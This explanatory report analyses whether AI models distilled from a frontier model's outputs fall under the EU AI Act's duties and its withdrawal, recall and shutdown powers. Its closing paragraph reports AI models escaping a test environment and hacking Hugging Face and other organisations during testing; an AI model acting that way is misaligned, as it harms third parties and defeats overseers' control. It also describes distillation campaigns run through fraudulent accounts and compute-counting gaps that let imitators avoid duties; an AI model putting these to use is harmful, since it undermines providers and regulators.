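# Whether models trained only on a frontier model's outputs fall under its developer's regulatory and shutdown duties

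## Models trained on another model's outputs, and what a shutdown duty is

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Outside companies can also use it on models they do not own, since anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. If a regulator orders a company to take a dangerous model off the market, a model that someone else distilled from it may keep running. Whether the distilled model comes under the original developer's duties, or under equal duties of its own, depends partly on what distillation copies from the original and partly on what a shutdown duty involves.

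### Weights, outputs and distillation

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. For today's leading models, the file of weights is probably several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until 2023. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make it. Most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) therefore guard the file closely. Their customers send a prompt over the internet to the developer's servers and get back text, which is the model's output.

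Distillation by an outsider usually takes the form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The outsider sends a large number of prompts to the teacher (the model whose outputs will be used for training) and saves the answers. Each prompt and its answer make one training example. A second model then predicts the teacher's answer in each example one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the second model's weights slightly to make the teacher's actual tokens more probable. The result is an imitator, a model that an outside party has trained on a teacher's outputs without access to the teacher's weights.

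An outsider who trains a model on another model's outputs has less information than a developer distilling its own model. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let q be the probabilities from the teacher, the model that produced the outputs, and p those from the model in training. The developer can read q directly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the divergence D(q ‖ p), a measure of how far p is from q, summed over all token positions. The outsider sees only the token y that the teacher produced. The target is then a single token with probability 1 instead of a full list of probabilities, and the divergence becomes −log p(y). Ordinary fine-tuning minimises this same quantity on any text, whoever wrote it.

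Suppose the teacher model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its developer can train another model on all three probabilities, while an outsider sees only one word, most often the first. But if the teacher samples words in those proportions, the outsider's data will show roughly the same proportions over many similar prompts, and the imitator's average training penalty is lowest when its probabilities match them. Collecting more outputs therefore makes up for some of the information the outsider cannot see, which helps explain why the campaigns AI companies complain of run to millions of requests.

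Researchers call the insider's version white-box distillation and the outsider's version black-box distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that white-box methods need the teacher's internal representations or token probabilities, which makes them impractical for models that customers reach only through a company's servers. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a black-box method, also describes a more elaborate technique that still takes only text from the teacher. In that technique, a separate program learns to score the teacher's answers above the imitator's, and the imitator trains towards answers that score well.

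*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a small experiment that fine-tuned other models on 4,000 of a teacher model's responses. The teacher answered a set of prompts with a cap on length and low randomness. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a comparatively small set of added numbers. The experiment then compared the models' answers to fresh prompts, before and after training, with the teacher's. The models in training never received the teacher's weights, internal states or training data.

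The imitator receives none of the teacher's weights. Training starts with random weights or those of some other base model and adjusts them. The imitator can differ from the teacher in size and internal layout, in which case no weight in one model even corresponds to a weight in the other. Toner concludes that a developer cannot steal a model wholesale through distillation. The developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but still has to do the rest.

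### Anthropic's allegation of February 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about Chinese firms distilling their models, and Toner judged Anthropic's report the most detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put over 16 million exchanges through its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers. They concentrated on coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model plans and carries out tasks with software tools.

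Some of the alleged traffic went beyond copying answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against a rubric, and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning (training by trial and score). Laboratories may also collect tasks from one model for another to practise on. Grades steer the second model's training, as answers do, but give it no text to imitate. Any legal definition of an imitator therefore needs to specify whether grades and tasks count as outputs, since a definition limited to copied answers would cover neither.

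Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other companies corroborated this in some cases. It did not publish the underlying logs. Such logs are direct evidence only that the laboratories collected Claude's outputs, because the training took place on machines Anthropic does not control. Its case is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that it is unclear from public information how much they gain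 from it.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory the same month naming six Chinese companies, including the three from February. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including US companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

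The two sides disagree less about distillation itself than their language suggests, since Anthropic also calls it legitimate and widely used. They disagree about permission and concealment, which are the issues that proposals to punish the taking of outputs address. A shutdown duty concerns the finished model and the harm it might do, and a model could be just as dangerous if its maker had paid for every answer and broken no contract.

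### Four cases

"Trained on another model's outputs" covers situations that the law may treat quite differently.

(a) A developer distils its own model, as Google does to make its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The developer holds both sets of weights and can train on the teacher's full probabilities.

(b) An outsider takes an open-weight base model, whose developer has published the weights for download, and fine-tunes it on a teacher's outputs. The experiment with 4,000 answers used this method. The resulting model gets its weights from the base model and part of its behaviour from the teacher.

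(c) An outsider trains a new model from random weights on data that includes a teacher's outputs. Those outputs may make up a small or large share of the data, and they may be introduced early in training or only in the last stages. Toner describes making such synthetic training data as a common use of distillation today. The February allegation fits this case best, since Anthropic accuses the three laboratories of improving their own models.

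(d) An outsider downloads or steals the teacher's weights and alters them. This case is included as a contrast to imitation, because the new model is made from the teacher's own weights. In EU law, the person who makes the change is a downstream modifier. Under European Commission guidelines, a downstream modifier takes on a model developer's duties only when the change uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original.

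One act can fall under two of these headings. If a company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on Claude's answers, that is case (b) for Anthropic and case (d) for the developer of the downloaded model. Any rule based on descent, meaning that one model was made from another's weights or outputs, would have to specify which source model counts, or whether both do.

### Withdrawal, recall and shutdown

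Product law has long distinguished withdrawing a dangerous product, as when shops stop selling a faulty heater, from recalling it, as when the manufacturer gets back heaters already in people's homes. The EU's AI Act keeps this distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure to return, take out of service or disable a system that users already have. Both definitions apply to AI systems, the products that companies build around models, and the 2026 amendments marked in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* did not change that. However, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request the withdrawal or recall of a model.

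Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access and customers have no copies to recall. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it quickly by taking down the download link, but a recall would mean reaching every copy on every machine, and the developer has no list of them. Withdrawing or recalling a teacher model has no effect on an imitator. If Anthropic deleted every copy of Claude tomorrow, a model already trained on Claude's answers would keep running, because it has its own weights and needs no connection to Claude.

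The Act does not define "shutdown", and people use the word for two different duties. The first is a duty to be able to stop a model. It applies before anything has gone wrong and is largely a matter of engineering and organisation: knowing where all the copies run, having a procedure that works, and giving someone the authority to use it. The second is a duty to stop the model when an authority orders it. A developer can meet the first duty for years without receiving an order, but if it has published its weights, it may receive one it cannot fully carry out. The original developer has no copy of an imitator's weights and no access to the machines the imitator runs on, so it could not obey an order to switch the imitator off unless the law first gave it some power over the company behind the imitator.

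### Two questions in one

The AI Act places its duties for models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many applications. A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model that has extra safety duties because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

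Asking whether an imitator "falls under" the original developer's duties can mean two things. Suppose the Commission makes a developer withdraw a teacher because the model gives usable help with biological weapons, and a company abroad offers an imitator that gives similar help. The first question is whether the teacher's developer must do anything about the imitator, such as look for it, report it or take its maker to court. The second is whether the imitator's maker must also withdraw its model, or be able to withdraw it, because it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

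The second reading depends on the words "because of where the model came from", which can be tested by comparing the imitator with an imagined twin that has identical weights and took the same amount of compute to make, but whose maker never used a teacher. A duty depends on descent only if the imitator's maker would owe it and the twin's maker would not. A provider's duties in the EU fail this test, because a company that sells a systemic-risk model there under its own name owes them whether or not Claude's answers were in the training data.

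In case (a) the two readings give nearly the same result, since one company made both models and would receive any order. In cases (b) and (c) there are two companies, often in different countries. The frontier developer may have only sold access to its model, and may have tried to stop the second company from using it. The second company chose which model's outputs to train on, and it alone holds the weights of the model that a regulator would want to shut down.

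## What the EU AI Act's rules on modified models cover

A company that places an imitator on the EU market may owe duties because it is that model's provider. The AI Act also has rules for companies that modify someone else's model, and these are the closest EU law comes to imposing duties because one model derives from another. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's duties for general-purpose models, has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, and says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

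The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines. In May 2026, its web page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the July 2025 publication date. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But it describes the 2025 compute threshold, and the second date is exactly a year after the real one, so a mistake is more likely than a new edition. The update also covers the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, and lists no change to the rules on modified models.

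### When a modifier becomes a provider

The rules start from two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Under recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, someone who modifies a model should owe a provider's duties only for the modification. Neither recital specifies how much change makes a new model, but the Commission does in section 3.2 of its guidelines.

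Under section 3.2, a downstream modifier becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took the idea from its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

A company cannot easily tell whether a change is significant, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. The modifier becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier becomes a provider when it uses more than 10^24 FLOP to change it. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model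 on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of a fixed threshold. For a systemic-risk model that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other model it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because 10^23 is the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. For the model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, this fallback is 30 times lower than the main criterion, so a modifier who doesn't know the original's training compute may have duties that they would not have if they knew it.

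A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes to the model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data used for the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties.

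It is less clear whether those safety duties are also limited to the modification. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published a draft for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Under the draft, the modifier of a systemic-risk model had to assess the risks of the modified model anew, and its duties were expressly not limited to the modification. The final text has no such sentence. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, treats the modifier's duties as limited to the modification without distinguishing one duty from another. However, the final guidelines apply the limit by name only to documentation, copyright and the training summary. Reading the limit as covering only those three duties makes more sense, since nobody can test a round of fine-tuning for danger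 apart from the model it produces.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines also state that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

### Whose weights the modifier changes

Section 3.2 assumes that a second company alters an existing model. The one-third criterion compares the compute used for the modification with the compute already used to train the same model, and recital 109 limits the second company's duties to what it added. Neither makes sense for a company that has only asked a model questions, because answering them doesn't change the model's weights. A company that trains another model on Claude's answers has therefore not modified Claude, no matter how many answers it collects or how much compute it uses.

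A footnote to section 3.2 supports this reading. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer supplies the training examples, while the developer runs the training and keeps the new weights, so either company could be called the modifier. The Commission says it will decide such cases individually, and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. An imitator's maker does less to the teacher than this customer does, because it never causes a change in the teacher's weights and has no control over them.

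In case (b), where an outsider fine-tunes an open-weight model on a teacher's answers, the "original model" in the one-third criterion is therefore the open-weight model. The teacher counts only as a source of training data, even if nearly everything that makes the new model dangerous came from the teacher.

### A developer's own distilled models

The one-third criterion applies only to outsiders who modify a model, not to a developer changing its own. Under section 2.2 of the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run on a large amount of data that builds its general abilities. Anything that the same provider, or someone acting for it, later develops from that run is still the same model, before or after release. The Commission defines "model" this broadly because providers may use development techniques that make it hard to tell where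 one model ends and the next begins. It names distillation among these techniques, along with quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits) and merging the weights of several models.

This leaves case (a), in which a developer distils its own model, partly unsettled. If the developer makes a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and training what remains on the large model's probabilities, the small model clearly comes from the large model's pre-training run, so the two are one model under section 2.2. If the developer instead starts the small model from random weights and trains it on trillions of tokens, with the large model's probabilities as targets, that looks like a separate large pre-training run, which ought to begin a new lifecycle. But the Commission named distillation as an example of the techniques that blur the boundary, and it did not limit the example to small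 models that reuse weights.

The April 2025 draft was easier to apply. The AI Office proposed to treat any model from another large pre-training run as distinct, and a provider's own later changes could also produce a distinct model if they used enough compute. In the final version, the European Commission dropped the rule on later changes and no longer explicitly states the one on pre-training runs. In its AI Act Service Desk FAQ, the Commission says it chose the broad definition for legal certainty, because nobody can yet draw a good boundary between an update and a new model. It adds that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

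If the small model counts as the same model as the large one, it shares the large model's systemic-risk status, and the provider's continuous risk assessment must cover both. It may also share the large model's compliance deadline, which is 2 August 2027 for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission accepts that this deadline can still apply to a version released now. If the small model counts as a separate model, the developer counts its compute separately, and it may fall below the systemic-risk threshold if it is small enough.

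Section 2.2 covers only development by the provider or on its behalf, so it does not apply to an outside company that collects the model's answers through resellers against the provider's wishes.

### Which computation counts

Both the one-third criterion and the 10^25 presumption depend on "training compute", which the Commission defines in Annex A.1 of the guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it means cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

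A company that builds on existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. It also has to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning material produced by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes data the company discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the company trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. But under Annex A.1, the company may leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".

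This exclusion probably covers an outsider who only collects a model's text. Some engineers reserve the word "distillation" for training on the parent model's probabilities, but in the Service Desk's FAQ the Commission describes the parent as the model generating the synthetic data, and says its training compute need not be included. The developer of an imitator therefore counts the compute used to generate the answers, but not the far greater compute used to train the parent.

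*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, says instead that a company that distils or quantises a model must count the original model's compute as well as its own. The final text contradicts this on distillation. The summary is probably right about quantisation, because a quantised model reuses the original's weights and Annex A.1 counts the compute behind reused weights. It may also reach the right result, for the wrong reason, when a developer distils its own model, because under section 2.2 the small version can be the same model as the large one.

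The Commission's position lies between its own draft and the advice of outside experts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed leaving a doubtful computation out of the training compute total if it neither directly updates the final model's weights nor creates training material that depends on the current state of the model in training. Generating text that any developer could store and reuse does neither, so they would not count that computation, although they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count. They would count a teacher model's computation when it supplies probabilities during training.

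| Computation | AI Office, draft of April 2025 | European Commission, final text | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that produced reused weights | Counts | Counts | Counts, but only for the largest of several source models |
| Generating private synthetic text | Counts, with estimates allowed | Counts, including discarded text | Does not count if reusable |
| Generating public synthetic text | No exemption | Need not count | Does not count if reusable |
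| Training the teacher | Not mentioned | Need not count | Does not count |

The study's approach would have favoured outsiders. A developer distilling its own model using the teacher's full output probabilities would have had to count the teacher's computation, but an outsider training on saved text from the teacher would not. The final text treats both cases the same way.

The guidelines give no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but Erben and colleagues offer one. They see no reliable way to work out how much of the compute spent on one model contributes to better data for another. They cite UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A company training on that dataset could not add up the compute behind it.

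### Fine-tuning a base model on 16 million answers

An example of case (b) shows how much the outcome depends on these rules. In this example, a company collects 16 million exchanges, the total in Anthropic's February allegation, each 5,000 tokens long. The teacher model uses 10^11 weights per token. The company takes an open-weight base model with 3.2 × 10^10 weights, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, and updates all the weights in one pass through the exchanges. The exchange lengths and model sizes are illustrative, and Anthropic did not allege that any of the three laboratories trained a model this way.

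The arithmetic uses two standard approximations, both found in Erben and colleagues' study. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each weight.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens collected | 1.6 × 10^7 × 5,000 | 8 × 10^10 tokens |
| Teacher's computation for the exchanges | 2 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
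| Fine-tuning the base model | 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 8 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Original training of the base model | 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The fine-tuning uses about 0.5% of the base model's original training compute. Because the base model is below the systemic-risk threshold, only computation that updates weights counts, so the compute the teacher model used to generate the training outputs is excluded. Including it would raise the figure to only 1.1%. The imitator's maker therefore does not become a provider under the indicative criterion.

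Changing the assumptions does not easily change this result. The number of weights is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out, leaving a comparison of the tokens used in the two stages of training. To reach a third, the company would need 5 × 10^12 tokens, or a billion exchanges of this length. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would bring the figure to about 5%. Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights, would lower the figure, since Erben and colleagues estimate that training with frozen weights takes about 4 FLOP per weight instead of 6.

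The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is much lower. The fine-tuning in the example uses a little under half of that, and three passes through the data would exceed it. But the fallback applies only if the company cannot estimate the base model's training compute. If the developer has published the model's size and number of training tokens, anyone can estimate it with one multiplication.

The AI Office's April 2025 draft would have produced the opposite result. It proposed fixed thresholds for modifiers, the lower at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The fine-tuning in the example uses five times that amount, so the imitator's maker would have become a provider, with duties limited to its modification. Those duties would have been mostly paperwork, but they would have included describing its new training data to the authorities on request, unless the exemption for free and open-source models applied.

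The company arguably counts as a provider even under the final text, because the underlying test is significant change, and compute is a poor measure of change when the training data come from a much stronger model. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a school mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A gain on one benchmark is weaker evidence of a change in general ability, but it shows that a modification using far less than a third of the original compute can matter. The Commission calls the one-third criterion indicative, so it could depart from it. But a company that had relied on the published figure would have a reasonable defence. The *General FAQ* treats the one-third mark as the test itself. The Commission also says in section 2.1, on which models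 are general-purpose, that a model below the compute threshold can still qualify, and section 3.2 has no equivalent sentence.

In this example, excluding the teacher's training keeps the company below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The base model's training, the company's fine-tuning and the teacher's computation for the answers add up to about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. If the teacher's developer had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train it and that counted too, the total would be about 5.3 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold. If the teacher's training also counted as part of the modification, the company would pass the one-third mark many times over and become the provider of a presumed systemic-risk model, although it had used only 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP of its own.

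Such a rule would cover serious imitators, but also nearly everyone else who trains on a model's outputs. It would add the same amount of teacher compute whether a company used 16 million answers or the 4,000 in the small experiment described earlier, so a student project could end up with the same total as an industrial campaign. Counting only a share of the teacher's compute for each imitator would avoid this, but it would require a kind of attribution that Erben and colleagues could not find a reliable way to make.

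The final guidelines also leave a gap where a small modification takes a model's total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. If a base model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and an outsider adds 2 × 10^23, the total passes that threshold, but the modification is only 2% of the original compute. The draft had a separate rule that made the modifier responsible as a systemic-risk provider if the total exceeded the threshold and the modifier knew, or should have known, the base model's compute. The AI Office's reason was that nobody would have assessed the base model for systemic risk. The final guidelines do not repeat the rule, so the Commission would have to argue that the modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

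### Training a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

In case (c), an outside company trains a new model from random weights and includes a teacher's outputs in the data. Suppose the training takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the company sells the model in the EU under its own name. The company has not altered an earlier model, so section 3.2 does not apply. It is an ordinary provider, and the Commission presumes that its model carries systemic risk because the training compute is twice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass that threshold, and the Commission expects it to estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run begins. It owes the full set of duties for the whole model.

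The teacher barely affects this result, because generating 16 million exchanges adds 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the total. The Commission lets providers report estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the company could be badly wrong about the teacher's size and still stay within that margin.

The teacher could matter if the company tried to rebut the presumption. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects benchmark results in support. The company would have trouble making that case if its model performed close to a leading teacher. Citing safety measures would not help, because the Commission does not accept them as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category.

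The result changes if a teacher's outputs let the company reach similar abilities with less training. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher would still not count, and generating the answers would bring the total up to the threshold only at about two billion exchanges of 5,000 tokens. Even then, the company could exclude that computation by making the data publicly accessible. The model would avoid the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated it on other grounds or showed that its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

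Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could focus on a manageable number of frontier models. At that level, even the 2 × 10^25 model would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk. They also warned that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Distillation already does this to some extent, since the computation that an imitator's developer is allowed to leave out of the total may be the largest one behind the model's abilities.

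## Whom a withdrawal, recall or shutdown order can bind

An imitator can stay outside the AI Act's safety duties if its training compute is low enough. Those duties apply in advance, but a regulator that finds a model dangerous will also want to take it off the market. The Commission's main power to do that for general-purpose models comes from Article 93 of the Act and applies only to providers.

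### What has to come first

The Commission would normally start by requesting information. *Article 91* of the Act entitles it to a provider's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the danger it poses, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, under which evaluators' access may include the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

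Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Act requires an earlier evaluation only for a request to reduce a systemic risk. That evaluation must have produced a "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal or recall, the Commission need only consider the measure "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

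Read literally, this means the Commission could demand the recall of a model it has never tested, but would have to test the model before demanding a milder safety fix. Relying on that reading would be unwise, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes, according to *Recital 169* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

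Article 93 also allows the withdrawal or recall of models without systemic risk. The maker of a new imitator trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, may have none of the extra safety duties, but the Commission can still request the model's withdrawal if the maker supplies it in the EU. The request would be harder to justify if the maker had met all the duties that did apply.

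The Act calls these measures requests. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, but none of these powers lets it switch off a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 has only this maximum, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company obeys, but does not expressly give the Commission a power to impose them. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

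The implementing regulation adds a faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs a prima facie finding, based on an initial view of the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. A provider could challenge this power because the regulation is based on two articles that authorise the Commission to set procedures, and neither mentions interim measures. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine.

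### What recalling a model would mean

Article 93 covers the withdrawal and recall of a model, but points 16 and 17 of Article 3 define those words only for AI systems. A court would probably adapt those definitions to models, which would leave some practical questions open. An order to stop offering a model in the EU would have a settled meaning, because Article 3 defines "making available on the market" for models as well as systems.

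One question is how far down the supply chain a recall goes. The recall of a system concerns copies that have reached deployers, the organisations that use it. A model often goes first to companies that build it into their own products. If those companies hold copies, a request under Article 93 does not bind them, though the provider can ask them to stop using the model or rely on its contracts with them.

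It is also unclear whether a recall has to succeed. Article 3 defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system, which suggests that a provider could comply by making a serious effort even if some copies remained in use. This reading would help a developer that had published its weights.

Neither definition requires anyone to delete a model. A recall would end the model's use as a product, but the developer could apparently keep the weights and use the model internally to write training data for its next one.

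### Who receives the order

The European Commission can address an Article 93 request to a provider anywhere in the world if that provider has placed the model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a first release in the EU through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app counts as placing a model on the market. When a company uploads its model to an online repository, the company, not the repository, is the provider. The Commission therefore could not use Article 93 to make the repository delete an imitator's weights or a cloud company stop running the imitator for a customer.

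Under the guidelines, the Commission can still act when an imitator's maker avoids Europe. Suppose a company in China releases an imitator and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but a German company builds it into a product and sells the product there. The German company then counts as the model's provider, and the Commission can address the request to it. If the Chinese company had not excluded the EU, it would be the provider, even if it had supplied the model only to a customer outside Europe.

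### Orders in the four cases

If the Commission orders the recall of a teacher, the effect on other models depends on how their makers built them.

| Case | Order to the teacher's provider | Separate order to the other model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A developer distils its own model | Covers the distilled model if both count as one model | Goes to the same company |
| (b) An outsider fine-tunes an open-weight base model on the teacher's outputs | Does not cover the imitator | Possible if the change makes the outsider a provider |
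| (c) An outsider trains a new model on the teacher's outputs | Does not cover the imitator | Possible if the outsider supplies a general-purpose model in the EU |
| (d) An outsider alters a copy of the teacher's weights | May cover copies the provider supplied, but does not bind the outsider | Possible if the change makes the outsider a provider |

In case (a), the uncertainty over whether a distilled version is a separate model matters little in practice, because the Commission can name both versions in one request.

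Case (b) is the hardest for the Commission. The outsider's fine-tuning may fall far below the one-third criterion. If it does, nobody seems to be the provider of the changed version unless the Commission argues that the change was significant anyway. The base model's developer did not make the change, and the teacher's developer supplied neither the original weights nor the changed ones.

If the company puts its imitator in a chatbot, it may be the provider of an AI system, and the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall would then apply to the chatbot. Under Article 79, national market surveillance authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But if the company publishes only the weights, there may be no AI system for a national authority to recall and no model provider for the Commission to address. This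 is probably the largest gap in the Act's coverage of imitators.

In case (c), the company is an ordinary provider, and the Commission can send it the same kind of request that it sent the teacher's developer. The Commission would need separate grounds, because a finding that the teacher helps people make biological weapons does not prove that the imitator does. The finding would still be a good reason to ask the imitator's maker for its documentation and to test its model, but the legal basis for any withdrawal would be the imitator's own risks.

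In case (d), a thief that sells an unaltered copy of the stolen weights under its own name has placed that copy on the market, but has not obviously "developed" it, as the definition of a provider requires. A recall addressed to the original developer would not naturally cover the copy either, because the developer did not supply it.

The Act also gives little guidance on whether a teacher's developer must act against imitators. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, which the Commission's guidelines say include cyberattacks and the exfiltration (copying out) of a model's weights. The Commission does not list the collection of answers through fraudulent accounts, which takes no weights. After an evaluation, the Commission could perhaps require a developer to make large-scale collection harder, on the ground that such collection spreads a dangerous ability. This measure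 would bind the developer in running its own service but would not affect imitators that already exist.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has made little formal use of these powers so far. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reported on 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, that the Commission was in talks with both companies. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had hacked three other organisations during testing. The same day, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, which is one of the three laboratories named in Anthropic's February allegation.

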